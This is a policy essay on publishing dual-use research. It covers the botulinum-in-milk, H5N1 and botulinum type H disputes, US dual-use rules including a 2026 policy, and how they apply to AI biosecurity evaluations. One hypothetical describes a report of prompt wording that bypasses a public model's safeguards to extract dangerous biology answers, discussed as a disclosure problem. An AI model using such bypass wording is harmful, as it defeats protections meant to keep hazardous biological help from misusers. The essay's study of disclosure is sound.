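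The scenario was old. Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association writes in a chapter of the Institute of Medicine's *Addressing Foodborne Threats to Health* (2006) that government scientists had studied it in the 1950s and that the Food and Drug Administration raised it with the industry in 2002. But much of that work took place in private, so officials' long familiarity with the idea doesn't show that an outsider could have found it.

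Alberts's reply also dealt more with the individual facts in the paper than with the effect of putting them together. HHS was worried about a detailed account of the system's weak points, and a model of a whole supply chain puts in one place information that a reader would otherwise have to collect from many. There is no sign that either side measured how long a competent outsider would take to gather the same information from public sources.

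Detlefsen also objected that debates of this kind tend to end with someone saying that terrorists already know everything in the paper. He said this overlooks people who are not terrorists in the usual sense, such as copycat criminals and the mentally ill, who might never have had the idea without the publicity. His evidence is thin, and includes a count of search results for the words "copycat" and "Columbine". He also quotes an account of research by the criminologist Ray Surette, which suggests that media coverage affects criminals' techniques more than their motivation, and that the size of the effect is unknown. Detlefsen had an industry to protect, and he counted frightening people away from milk as a harm. But he was right that "already public" is a poor answer to an attention hazard. His objection applies more strongly to the newspaper article than to a mathematical paper that few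 people would read.

Two critics of the paper gave a better defence of publishing it. Wein had written in the *New York Times* that a terrorist could make the toxin by following a manual on the internet. Milton Leitenberg and George Smith wrote in a rejoinder, posted by the Federation of American Scientists, that they had a copy of the manual and that its value was greatly exaggerated. They said it left out essential information, and that using the rest required equipment and experience that jihadi groups did not have. Leitenberg added in a chapter for the Institute of Medicine that the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which several medical papers credited with making botulinum toxin, had apparently never obtained the bacterium. He found only two cases since 1945 of anyone deliberately putting a pathogen or toxin into American food.

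The hardest part of the attack was therefore making the toxin. Wein and Liu's calculations assumed that a terrorist could get enough of it. Their paper didn't make the toxin any easier to produce, which is a stronger reason for publishing than the one Alberts emphasised. The academy was probably right to publish, but its argument that the information was already available was only partly convincing.

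Leitenberg and Smith thought the casualty estimate was close to worthless. Three of its inputs were each uncertain by a factor of a thousand or more. In the extreme case where each inflated the estimate by a factor of a thousand, the true figure would be a billionth of the published one. An estimate this uncertain would be of little use to someone planning an attack, even though it made a frightening headline.

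### What secrecy did to the milk estimate

One of the three uncertain inputs was how much of the toxin would survive pasteurization. Detlefsen says Wein relied on research into other foods because the studies that used milk were not publicly available. Dairy companies had quietly strengthened their pasteurization about a year before the paper came out, according to an internal document that Leitenberg and Smith cite. The academy learned of this only when it met officials to discuss the objection, and Alberts then said the country might be safer than the paper suggested. *PNAS* made no substantive changes to the paper.

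The industry's discretion had therefore helped make the paper more alarming. In principle, HHS could have prevented this by putting Wein in touch with someone who knew the unpublished results, since it had a copy of the paper months before publication.

The figure that mattered most, the effect of pasteurization on the toxin in milk, was not "already public", but Wein and Liu could not have disclosed it because they didn't have it. Five years after their paper, *The Case of Botulinum Toxin in Milk* (2010), an experimental paper whose title repeats their subtitle, reported that its authors still knew of no existing data on the question. Openness did eventually lead to an experiment.

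There is no public record of anyone attempting the attack since, but such attacks were extremely rare before the paper as well, so this is weak evidence about the effect of publishing it. The dispute is more useful for judging the 2003 statement, because *PNAS* had given the paper the special security review that the editors promised, and the government still objected at the last minute. Elisa Harris, an arms control analyst at the University of Maryland, told Check that the statement was "not sufficient" and that journals needed real guidelines for assessing manuscripts.

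### Bird flu and the request to cut the methods

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts set up by the US government, held its first meeting two days after the milk paper appeared, and Alberts suggested that it use the paper as a case study. The board's early reviews favoured publication. In 2005 it reviewed work on the reconstructed influenza virus of 1918, which had killed tens of millions of people, and recommended that the journals publish the work with added text about the benefits to public health. *Science* published its paper without that text.

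The board was much stricter in 2011. That September, Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands told a conference in Malta that his team had made the H5N1 bird flu virus contagious between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. H5N1 had killed many of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread reliably from person to person. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, got a similar result with a different experiment. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The US government had funded both teams, and the board received both papers in November.

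The board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the data on mutations and "methodological and other details that could enable replication" (quoted in The World's *Publishing data on new disease strains draws concern of intelligence analysts*, 2016). The board thought that a general warning that H5N1 could adapt to mammals would be useful to health officials, while the full account would help some person, organisation or government to make a similar virus.

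The possible harm was far greater than in the milk case because flu is contagious. Lewis and colleagues cite World Health Organization (WHO) figures of 454 deaths among 860 confirmed H5N1 cases, which is 53%, although they give it as 58%. The true rate is probably lower because mild infections often go unnoticed. The 1918 virus had a fatality rate of about 2.5% and killed at least 50 million people.

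But the danger of a pandemic also strengthened the argument for publishing. All of Fouchier's mutations already existed in wild bird flu viruses, though not together in one strain. Supporters of publication argued that laboratories monitoring the virus needed to know which changes to look for. Opponents replied that printing the genetic sequences would make it much easier to produce a dangerous strain. Both sides were talking about the same few pages, so an editor could not remove the harmful information without losing the useful information too.

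### Who would get the full version?

The obvious compromise was to print a shortened paper and give the missing details to scientists who needed them. *Science*, which Alberts now edited, said its response would depend on the government producing a clear plan for sharing those details, but the government had none.

Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, later told the National Academies that he thought the idea impractical. Somebody would have to hold the data, decide who was entitled to see it and set up a way to provide it, and he doubted that anything sent to a university or a public health laboratory could stay confidential. He also argued that cutting key methods prevents other scientists from reviewing a result properly or building on it. In 2012 *Nature* adopted a general policy against redacting key findings or sending them only to selected readers.

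Restricting the results also posed a legal problem. US export controls exempt openly published research, but researchers who agree to restrict their results may lose that exemption and might then need a licence to share details with colleagues abroad. This would have been a considerable nuisance for an international flu network. The Dutch government did try to apply its own export controls to Fouchier's work.

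Cutting the methods would also not have addressed another common objection, that the experiments were too dangerous to perform at all. Gigi Gronvall, whose account of the dispute the National Academies quote, found that many scientists and security experts opposed the work simply because they thought it was unsafe, and that they mainly feared an accident. The virus already existed in two laboratories, whatever the journals printed. Publication could still raise this risk if it led more laboratories to repeat the work, but the important decision was the earlier one to fund it.

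### Why the board changed its mind

In February 2012 the WHO held a meeting in Geneva, attended mainly by flu researchers and public health officials. They preferred full publication after a delay to immediate publication of shortened papers, and they supported extending a pause that flu scientists had already placed on this kind of research. They gave heavy weight to the difficulty of sharing the details selectively and to the need for countries where the virus was circulating to keep sharing samples and information. Many of them had a stake in the outcome because they worked on influenza, but they also knew better than most what the surveillance laboratories could use.

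The authors revised their papers, and the board met again at the end of March. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 that the journal should publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further changes to the text.

The board gave two main reasons. It no longer thought that the papers would immediately enable someone to endanger the public, and it had heard new evidence that knowing the specific mutations could improve surveillance. Fouchier had also clarified that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died. Many people had thought the virus was airborne and highly lethal.

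These reasons are respectable, but they don't quite explain the size of the reversal. The revised papers still contained the mutations and methods that the board had wanted to remove. The board had mostly changed its view of what a reader could do with those details and what health officials would lose without them. Six members were still unconvinced about Fouchier's paper. The board had first recommended a restricted version before anyone had a way to distribute the full one. It now asked the government to quickly develop a system of controlled access to sensitive research, so it evidently had not abandoned the idea of restricting details.

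*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, six and seven months after the board received them. By then the US government had introduced new rules for overseeing such research. Six years later, Lewis and colleagues still considered the arguments about publication largely unresolved. There is no public evidence that anyone has misused either paper, but if the added risk was, say, one in a thousand, we should expect that whether or not the board was right. The benefit has also been hard to measure. Knowing which mutations to watch for is useful, but a health agency that finds one in a bird still has to work out whether it matters in that strain.

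The dispute probably increased the attention hazard, because Fouchier had announced the result before any board saw the manuscript and the international argument then lasted for months. The US National Research Council had warned in 2004 that scientists often circulate findings long before they submit a paper.

### Botulinum toxin H

In 2013 researchers at California's state health department announced an eighth type of botulinum toxin, which they called type H because the seven known types were A to G. They reported in two papers that its genetic sequence differed substantially from those of the known types and that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it. If they were right, someone poisoned with type H could not be treated in the usual way.

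Scientists who describe a new gene normally deposit its sequence in a public database. The California team asked the journal for permission to withhold the sequence because it might have made the toxin easier to obtain. The journal agreed, explaining that nobody had yet developed an antitoxin. The embargo was tied to hazard decay, since the information would become much less dangerous once doctors had a treatment. The researchers and the journal made the decision themselves, and the paper is not on the National Academies' list of manuscripts that the NSABB reviewed.

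In some respects, this decision was more careful than either of the others. The team acted before publication, withheld only the most sensitive item and still told doctors that the toxin existed. The stakes also seemed to support withholding the sequence. Most people couldn't have used it, but a well-equipped group might have been able to, and an untreatable poison would have attracted such a group.

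However, the decision depended on the team's own laboratory tests, and withholding the material made those tests difficult to check. The team later shared strains of the bacterium with other laboratories, whose results contradicted both original claims. The sequence was less unusual than the first papers suggested, and existing antitoxins worked. These results became public in 2015, nearly two years after the announcement.

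The condition for ending the embargo had therefore been met before it began, because doctors already had a treatment. The people who might have discovered this didn't have what they needed to test it.

Even if the original claims had been right, the embargo would have made an antitoxin harder to develop. The researchers planned to keep the sequence secret until there was an antitoxin, but Lewis and colleagues point out that restricting the toxin and its sequence severely limited the number of research groups able to work on a treatment. A software embargo usually avoids this problem because the person who receives the private report can write the patch.

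It is hard to say how much harm the delay did. Other scientists lost time they could have spent studying the toxin, and health officials wrongly believed for nearly two years that there was a gap in their defences. Nobody is known to have been harmed by type H in that time for lack of an antitoxin, and since the existing antitoxins worked, a delay in developing a new one would not have caused deaths. The delay would have been much more harmful if the toxin had really been untreatable.

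In a commentary on the retest, Paul Keim, a microbiologist who had chaired the NSABB during the H5N1 dispute, accepted that scientists should identify and reduce the risks of their work. But he argued that they also have a duty to let others develop countermeasures, and that it was unethical to impede competitors for "personal, professional, or commercial motives". This doesn't show that the California team had such motives, but a laboratory that keeps a dangerous discovery to itself also keeps its rivals from studying it.

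The NSABB had seen a milder version of the same problem in November 2011, when it reviewed a paper about an anthrax vaccine. As written, the paper seemed like it might be dual-use research of concern. But the board also found serious scientific weaknesses in it, and concluded that correcting them would probably remove the security concern. An exaggerated result can look more dangerous than the real one, so a reviewer needs to check whether a frightening claim is true before deciding how to contain it.

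For type H, Lewis and colleagues thought the worst plausible outcome was a new weapon of terror rather than a global catastrophe, because even governments had found botulinum toxin hard to spread widely. They leaned towards at least limited disclosure. The team could have sent strains and the sequence to a few qualified laboratories at the start, with a deadline for reporting on the antitoxins, and kept the sequence out of the public database until then.

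## US rules on dual-use research, applied to AI evaluations

The journal editors who met in 2003 could not define what information was too dangerous to print. In 2007 the NSABB, the board that later reviewed the H5N1 papers, proposed a definition of dual-use research of concern (DURC), and US officials later based rules for federally funded laboratories on it. Those rules apply to few AI evaluators. But the board wanted to know whether other people could misuse what research reveals, and an evaluator has to answer the same question before publishing a test.

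### The definition, clause by clause

NSABB's *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential* defined dual-use research of concern (DURC) as research that "can be reasonably anticipated to provide knowledge, products, or technologies" that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or equipment. Officials later required the threat to be "significant", and in May 2024 they replaced "directly" with "no, or only minor, modification". Research had to meet every part of the definition to count as DURC.

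"Reasonably anticipated" refers to what people who know the field would expect, which is narrower than what a worried reader can imagine. The term has no numerical threshold. The nearest equivalent in current US policy is an outcome that relevant experts would expect with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes anything technically possible but very unlikely. Careful reviewers could still disagree about whether a 2% chance is trivial, and the board admitted that any such judgement is subjective. The definition also depends on "current understanding", so what counts as reasonably anticipated can change. For AI it changes often, because each new model changes what an expert would expect an unskilled reader to be able to do.

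The phrase "no, or only minor, modification" limits the definition to information that someone could misuse almost as is. A working procedure might qualify, but a finding that would take another year of research to turn into a weapon does not. The board told reviewers to ask whether a misuser would have to combine the information with something else, and whether that was already available. However, the definition does not specify who would make the modification. A change that is minor for a virologist may be impossible for a novice, though a good AI model may make it minor for the novice too.

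"Significant threat" refers to scale. The board was concerned with threats to whole populations, so a method of poisoning one person would not qualify. This clause is the easiest for AI evaluators to apply, at least for contagious diseases.

The board said that scientists could still do and publish research given this label, but should think about it carefully from the start.

### Seven kinds of result

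The definition is hard to apply on its own, so the board listed seven kinds of result that deserve a closer look, adapted from a 2004 National Research Council report. The board also gave examples of work that probably would not be of concern, which are at least as helpful as the examples of work that would be.

| A result that could help someone... | Might be of concern | Unlikely to be of concern |
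|---|---|---|
| Make an agent or toxin more harmful | Making seasonal flu as deadly as the 1918 strain | Standard genetic studies of what makes a microbe virulent |
| Disrupt immunity or a vaccine | Altering a virus to weaken the immune response | Studies of how cancer drugs suppress immunity |
| Defeat treatment or detection | Making a dangerous bacterium resistant to an antibiotic | Routine antibiotic selection in harmless laboratory bacteria |
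| Make an agent more stable, contagious or easy to spread | Genetic changes that increase transmission | No clear example; the board treated gene therapy and crop spraying as hard cases |
| Change which hosts or tissues it infects | Making an animal disease infect people | Weakening a virus to make a vaccine |
| Make a population more susceptible | Undermining the normal immune defences of a population | Developing immune-suppressing drugs for transplant patients |
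| Create a new agent or bring back an extinct one | Reconstructing the 1918 flu virus | Standard laboratory variants similar to natural viruses |

Nearly everything in the table involves changing a pathogen or its host. None of the seven entries covers making an ordinary, existing agent easier to obtain or grow, although this was the hardest part of the imagined attack on the milk supply and is what many AI evaluations measure. However, the board warned that research outside the list could still meet the definition, and that research on the list might not.

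### The board's tools for deciding what to publish

The board started from a presumption of openness and wanted any restriction to be "the rare exception rather than the rule". Its questions for reviewers largely overlap with the four criteria for marginal hazard. Reviewers consider whether the information is new, how much skill and equipment a misuser would need, whether countermeasures exist, and whether misuse could happen now or only years from now. They also consider the benefits, including how soon those would arrive.

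If the risks look serious, the reviewer has three things to adjust, separately or together:

- Content: publish as it stands, add context about safety and benefits, or remove the sensitive details.
- Timing: publish now, or wait for a clearly defined endpoint that everyone has agreed on.
- Distribution: publish to everyone, to named categories of people who need the information, or to nobody.

This is more useful than a choice between publishing and suppressing. An evaluator could publish a trial's results immediately but send the task instructions only to a government institute. The board added that restricting distribution was not realistic for most journals, though it might suit an earlier stage of a project. Four years later it recommended restricted distribution for the H5N1 bird flu papers, and the plan failed partly because no one had a way to do it. Restricting distribution is easier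 for AI companies, since they often publish their own reports and already work with a small group of outside testers.

The tools are weakest on attention hazards. Reviewers are supposed to consider "sensationalism", but the board was worried about public panic and misunderstanding, and did not ask whether the coverage might give someone the idea of misusing the research. Some of the remedies it suggested could make that problem worse, such as editorials in the popular press and, for the most sensitive findings, a press conference.

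### From the 2012 policy to the 2026 policy

The government announced its first DURC policy in March 2012, as the H5N1 dispute was ending. It covered 15 agents and toxins and seven types of experiment similar to those on the board's list. Funders could require a plan to reduce the risks, which could include limits on where and how scientists published or a request that they voluntarily redact details. According to the National Academies, by 2017 no agency had reported using a voluntary redaction under the policy.

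The word "voluntary" reflects a 1985 directive by President Reagan, which said that the results of basic research should stay unrestricted as far as possible and that the government should use classification where national security required control. Later administrations reaffirmed this, so unless officials classified the work, they could influence publication mainly through grant conditions.

A 2014 policy made universities and other institutions responsible for reviewing their own projects, and 2017 guidance added checks before agencies funded work on enhanced pandemic pathogens. In May 2024 the government combined these rules into one policy that covers more research and divides it into two categories. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most of this research, planned to apply the policy from 6 May 2025.

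On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that halted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and called for a new policy. Gain-of-function experiments of this kind make a biological agent more dangerous. Agencies then acted separately. Kuiken (2025), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, reports that NIH issued a notice about terminating and suspending grants, and the Department of Agriculture wrote its own guidance.

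The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and released on 28 July, replaces the policies of 2012, 2014 and 2024 and the guidance of 2017. Agencies may not fund research with a biological agent if the research aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes and could have "significant negative societal consequences". An independent board must review research that only might achieve one of those outcomes. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

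The 2026 policy's seven outcomes are nearly the same as the NSABB's, but officials now use them for a different purpose. The NSABB said it was concerned with the misuse of research results, not the conduct of the research. The 2026 policy is mainly about which experiments should happen. The NSABB's definition, though superseded, is therefore the better guide for deciding whether to publish a document.

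### Computation, publication and the guidance that was due in November

Under the 2026 policy, research that stays on a computer is "not prohibited", even if scientists use it to design new pathogens, as long as it involves no country, institution or person that the government considers a security risk. If a scientist then proposes to make the designed agent, the ordinary rules apply. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out that the White House chose to set up a group to monitor AI in biology instead of banning funding for research that uses it. Officials had gone a little further in 2024, when they recommended oversight of computer models that could help design dangerous agents.

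The policy can cover research that it doesn't prohibit. An institution that receives federal life-science funding has to check all of its life-science research against the policy's definitions, which include bioinformatics. UNL's *Federal policy updates for life sciences researchers* (2026), a notice to staff at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, describes the policy as applying to computational research as well as experiments. That is a fair reading of the duty to check, but a reader could easily mistake it for a statement about what the government forbids. It is less clear whether a purely computational project might ever need to go to the independent board.

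The policy is mostly advisory on publication. If a journal asks authors to declare covered research in a cover letter, they must describe their precautions, any conditions the funder placed on information, and the status of their institution's review. Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures for such papers, and editors "could consider" stricter review. Nobody needs the government's permission to publish, but a funder can influence publication through the risk plan, for example by requiring scientists to warn a journal before submitting a paper. Institutions must also avoid releasing information that compromises national security, a broad instruction with little explanation.

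The policy also lists an information hazard among the harmful consequences that can make research dangerous. This has limited importance for AI evaluators because the research must still involve a biological agent and one of the seven outcomes. A hazardous document without such an experiment behind it does not meet the definition. ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, writes in its summary that the government does not intend the policy to impede publication of basic or applied research.

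Much depends on guidance from the agencies, which the policy requires within 120 days in one section and 180 in another. Counted from 20 July, these deadlines fall on 17 November 2026 and 16 January 2027. NIH committed to the earlier one in its *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still described potentially dangerous work as paused until NIH set its own requirements. CITI Program's *Understanding the New USG Policy for High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a webinar on 28 September, was for people who wanted to understand the policy before the guidance came out. No agency guidance is publicly known as of early December, but the latest clear evidence that it had not been issued is from September.

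### Three AI outputs under the criteria

Imagine that an AI company has paid for three biological evaluations with its own money and wants to publish a document from each.

The first document is a set of 300 questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong, with answers written by virologists. The second is the protocol of a trial in which novices tried basic laboratory tasks on a harmless microbe, some with an AI model and some without. It includes notes on where they got stuck. The last is a report that a certain way of wording requests bypasses a public model's safeguards and gets it to answer dangerous biology questions.

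| Test | Question set | Trial protocol | Safeguard report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it life-science research? | Doubtful | Yes | Almost certainly not |
| Would experts expect it to provide misusable knowledge? | For some answers | Perhaps, in the notes | Yes, if it includes the wording |
| Does it need little or no modification? | Rarely | For some steps | Yes, until the company fixes the safeguard |
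| Is the threat significant? | Only for some topics | Probably not, if the tasks are basic | Depends on what the model can then provide |
| Does it match one of the seven categories? | A few questions might | No | No |
| Does the 2026 policy prohibit it? | No | No | No |

Most of the questions don't meet the definition. Experts wrote the answers from what they already knew, and a tip about a failed experiment is of little use to someone who hasn't got as far as running it. But a few answers may record practical knowledge that nobody has written down, and a few may deal with something like making a virus spread more easily. A reviewer who judged the set as a single item would have to approve or reject all of it. If reviewers instead judged each question separately and flagged 15 of the 300, the company could publish the other 285 and still show readers what the test was like.

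The answers could also be more hazardous together than individually, so the reviewer should apply the board's question, what else a misuser would need, to the whole collection as well as to each item.

The trial protocol is the only document of the three that plainly describes life-science research, yet it raises the least concern under the rules. The participants used a harmless microbe and did nothing to make it dangerous, so none of the seven outcomes is expected. The microbe might not even count as a biological agent, which under the 2026 policy has to be capable of causing harm. The board's examples also treat routine laboratory techniques as unlikely to be of concern. That is reasonable for the techniques, but the notes on where beginners got stuck could help someone produce a dangerous microbe without changing it, if the same skills apply. The definition could cover such notes, but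 a reviewer who looked only at the seven categories would miss them.

If a university with federal life-science funding ran the trial, its researchers would have to check the project against the 2026 definitions and consider "informational" risks as well as biological ones, even if the AI company paid for it. They could then properly conclude that the prohibition did not cover the trial. An AI company that takes no federal research money is only "strongly encouraged" to set up an equivalent review, although the government warns that failure to do so may affect its eligibility for future funding and contracts.

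The safeguard report falls outside the rules at the first step because it is about software. This is odd, since a reader could use its wording without modification. The harm would depend on the model behind the safeguard. The report adds little if the model offers no more information than a textbook, but it could be the most dangerous of the three documents if the model can guide a novice through difficult laboratory work.

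The board's communication tools fit this case much better than its definition does. One of the board's questions is whether information reveals a weakness in public health or safety preparedness, and a broken safeguard can reasonably count as one. The option of waiting for an agreed endpoint also suits a flaw that the company can fix. The evaluator would tell the company, agree to wait for a set date or a successful retest, and publish afterwards. With the same tools, the evaluator would change the content of the question set and probably limit the distribution of the trial notes.

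The outcome would be different for a federally funded experiment that did alter a pathogen to test an AI model's advice. US rules could prohibit such a project outright, before anyone had to decide how to publish it.

### From pathogens to AI capabilities

*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) uses the same categories at an earlier stage, when deciding what to test. It mostly covers models trained on biological data, such as genetic sequences and protein structures, rather than chatbots. For each category of dual-use research, it gives an example of an AI capability that would produce the same result. For instance, a DURC reviewer asks whether an experiment makes a virus better at evading immunity, so an evaluator would ask whether a model can design such a virus.

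When they wrote, only their example about evading immunity had been fully realised and confirmed in the laboratory. Researchers had used computers to explore the design of more toxic molecules, and other capabilities were in development. More recently, *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (2026) reports that models can increasingly predict which hosts a virus can infect and what its mutations will do, which once took experiments on animals. This capability corresponds closely to the category about changing hosts.

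Pannu and colleagues make two recommendations that matter for publication. They want evaluators to test for capabilities rather than knowledge of particular pathogens, because biologists now move traits between organisms and a list of species soon becomes outdated. They would also put pandemic-scale harms first, because a poison can kill many people but, unlike a contagious agent, does not spread by itself.

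Both choices would make some method descriptions safer to publish. "The model improved a harmless virus's ability to enter cells" tells readers about a capability without naming a pathogen to try it on. Pannu and colleagues mention the US government's interest in "peaceful proxy" tests of this kind, in which evaluators measure a worrying skill on a safe substitute. A proxy reduces the data hazard and the risk of an accident. But publishing the result still reveals that the model has the skill, which is an idea hazard whichever virus the evaluators used. The substitute may also behave differently from the pathogen it stands in for, which would make a reassuring result less reliable.

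Some companies had told outsiders that their biosecurity tests were too hazardous to share. Pannu and colleagues suggest secure, private ways for developers to show their tests to one another and to governments, but they don't propose a rule for what to make public. Their suggestion is the board's option of limited distribution. It would let competent people find mistakes, although academics and independent critics would still be left out unless somebody admitted them.

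### Should evaluators borrow the criteria?

There is a good case for applying the US definition of dual-use research to AI evaluations. Biologists have argued about its categories for two decades and have discovered many of the difficulties, experience that most AI developers lack. A reviewer applying the definition must also name the knowledge, the misuse and the scale of the harm, which is harder than saying that a document feels dangerous. And the definition would give a company and its critics a common standard. A company that withheld an answer key could say which clause the key met, and an independent reviewer could check.

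One objection is that lists miss new hazards. Pannu and colleagues report a long-standing complaint that lists of pathogens are both too specific and too ambiguous, and add that such lists can create a false sense of security. They propose a list of capabilities instead, which they describe as illustrative. Judging by the three outputs, the objection seems to apply to the seven categories too. The categories would miss the trial notes and the safeguard report, and they do not cover cyberattacks.

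Other critics think that vague wording deters useful work, and they can now point to the 2026 policy. The government described the policy as a shift from lists to risk assessment, much as Pannu and colleagues recommend for AI. Complaints about uncertainty followed within days. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls on such research, said that the ways of implementing the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Gigi Gronvall thought the policy was meant to chill research into infectious diseases. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad categories could stop work needed for future outbreaks.

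The pauses that began in 2025 illustrate this. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese-language news report from 虎嗅网, counts 40 paused projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Tuberculosis was not on the 2012 list of 15 agents. A narrow list would have exempted the tuberculosis projects, but it would also have exempted dangerous experiments on any microbe that nobody had thought to include. Some of the paused projects may have deserved scrutiny, but the count doesn't show how many.

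A vague definition does less harm when the penalty for misreading it is small. A laboratory that misjudges the 2026 definition can lose years of funding, so its lawyers have good reason to be cautious. An AI evaluator who uses the older definition as a checklist risks only a few days' delay and a conversation with a biosecurity expert. For a company, the greater danger is probably that it will use a flexible phrase such as "significant threat" to justify keeping an embarrassing test private.

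Evaluators should therefore borrow the definition and the communication tools, and treat the seven categories as reminders of where to look. They should also pair each worrying example with a similar one that is fine to publish, as the board does. The 2026 policy has no such pairs, which may be partly why scientists find the policy hard to predict. For AI evaluations, one pair might be a question about the general purpose of a laboratory technique and a question whose answer fixes a specific fault in that technique. Another might be a safeguard's failure rate and the wording that makes the safeguard fail.

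## RAND's review form for biosecurity findings

An evaluator who borrows the US definition of dual-use research still needs a procedure for applying it to a particular report. In October 2025, RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats and emerging technologies, published the procedure it designed for its own projects. It takes up most of the working paper in which Atanda and colleagues overstated how much al-Qaeda drew on scientific journals, but that mistake doesn't affect the procedure.

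The centre kept most of the 2024 US definition and dropped the requirement that the information come from life-science research. A report on an AI model can therefore qualify. Other forms can leave such work out. Under NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks* (2026), which a US non-profit wrote for organisations that fund biology, a reviewer first checks whether a project is entirely computational. If it is, the reviewer has to turn to other guidelines, because NTI is still developing its own. RAND needs something more complete because it publishes AI evaluations itself, such as Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*

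### Two questionnaires, each completed twice

The lead researcher completes Part I while writing the project proposal. It has ten questions and takes less than half an hour. The first question is whether the project is likely to discover a new type of information hazard, create a new instance of a known type, or make an existing one worse. A researcher who answers "yes" or "maybe" then describes the information, the harm it might cause, who might exploit it, how to reduce the risk, and how the team plans to share its results. Part I also has a section on benefits, including those unrelated to biosecurity. Managers use the answers to decide whether the project should go ahead.

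Part II has 16 questions and takes about an hour. The team completes it within eight weeks of starting work, and no later than the project's midpoint, by which time they should have a better idea of what they will find. The team gives more detail on how new and accessible the information is and who might use it, then scores the likelihood of harm. The last six questions are about controlling, detecting and tracing misuse. Few scientists know much about these subjects, so "I don't know" is an acceptable answer.

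When the project ends, and before publication, the team completes both parts again, and managers compare the two sets of answers to catch unexpected hazards. This suits AI evaluations, since nobody knows at the proposal stage how well the model will perform. The paper is inconsistent about projects that get a "no" on the opening question. In one place the process ends there, but in another every approved project still completes Part II. The second rule is safer, because a "no" at the proposal stage is only a prediction.

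Atanda and colleagues tested the questions in a tabletop exercise and in dry runs on RAND projects. They don't give the results, so it is unclear how often two reviewers would give the same report the same score.

### From answers to a recommendation

The scoring has five steps:

1. The team gives a score from 1 to 5 on each of four likelihood questions and four consequence questions.
2. It averages each set.
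3. It converts the averages into "anchored" scores that fit the matrix.
4. It finds the matching cell in a five-by-five matrix, which gives a risk group.
5. It looks up the recommended action for that group.

| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Go ahead, with no restrictions |
| Intermediate | Go ahead, but publish without hazardous information such as the methodology or sensitive datasets |
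| High | Go ahead, but share the results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

The paper's hypothetical study scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequence. This puts it in the intermediate group, so the centre would do the research and publish the results without the methodology or the sensitive data.

The likelihood scores come from ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. RAND reduced the directive's seven probability ranges to five by merging the lowest two and the highest two. A score of 3 therefore means a 45 to 55% chance, which is very high for the misuse of a single study.

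Consequence scores run from "negligible" to "catastrophic". They draw on questions about managing the consequences, so a team that expects good detection may give a lower score. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, objects to a similar practice in engineering, where a fault gets a lower risk score if it can be detected, even though it is just as harmful. The objection is weaker for biology, since detecting an outbreak early can save many lives, although tracing the attacker afterwards does little for people who are already ill.

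A more serious problem is that averaging can greatly overstate likelihood. Suppose the four likelihood answers cover steps that must all happen, such as finding a report, understanding it, trying to use it and succeeding. If the first three each have a 90% chance and the last has a 1% chance, the scores are 5, 5, 5 and 1. The average is 4, which means a chance of 55 to 80%, but the real chance is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.7%. Averaging can also hide a severe consequence, because one 5 and three 1s average to 2. As Krisper points out, scores like these only rank things, so arithmetic on them has no defined meaning.

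The "critical" recommendation can also come too late. The scores depend on Part II, which the team first completes after work has begun. By the final assessment, the research is finished. Managers can stop a dangerous proposal at Part I, but they must decide without scores.

### Scoring a hypothetical AI evaluation

A hypothetical research centre tests whether AI agents can use biological design software with little human help. Its draft report contains success rates for six models, descriptions of 40 tasks, worked solutions to ten of them, and the prompts that performed best. The lead researcher answers "maybe" to the form's opening question and completes the rest of the form. The table shows where each of the four criteria for marginal hazard would apply.

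| Criterion | Where it enters the form | What the researcher might write |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual availability | Written answers on novelty and accessibility | Most tasks resemble examples in public software manuals, but the ten worked solutions are new |
| Actionability | Written description of the information, and the test of "no, or only minor, modification" | A reader could copy the solutions but would still need a laboratory |
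| Who could use it | Written answers on potential misusers | Trained biologists who can't program would gain most |
| Hazard decay | Mainly the second round of answers | Public AI models may be able to produce the solutions within a year |

The form leaves all four criteria mostly to the narrative. They affect the scores only through the researcher's overall judgement, so two people could agree on every entry in the table and still choose different scores. Hazard decay gets the least attention. The last assessment takes place before publication, and the procedure sets no date for reconsidering anything the centre withholds.

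Suppose two reviewers score the report. The first is thinking about a pandemic and gives a likelihood of 1 and a consequence of 5. Atanda and colleagues write that the matrix can put such unlikely but severe events in the intermediate group. The second is thinking about someone who copies a worked solution and does minor damage, and gives a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2, as in the paper's example, which is also intermediate. The reviewers disagree about what might go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be, but their scores lead to the same recommended action.

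That action is also too blunt for this report, because the success rates contain no instructions, while the worked solutions might save a misuser weeks. The centre could get a more useful answer by scoring each part separately, which would take longer but require no change to the form.

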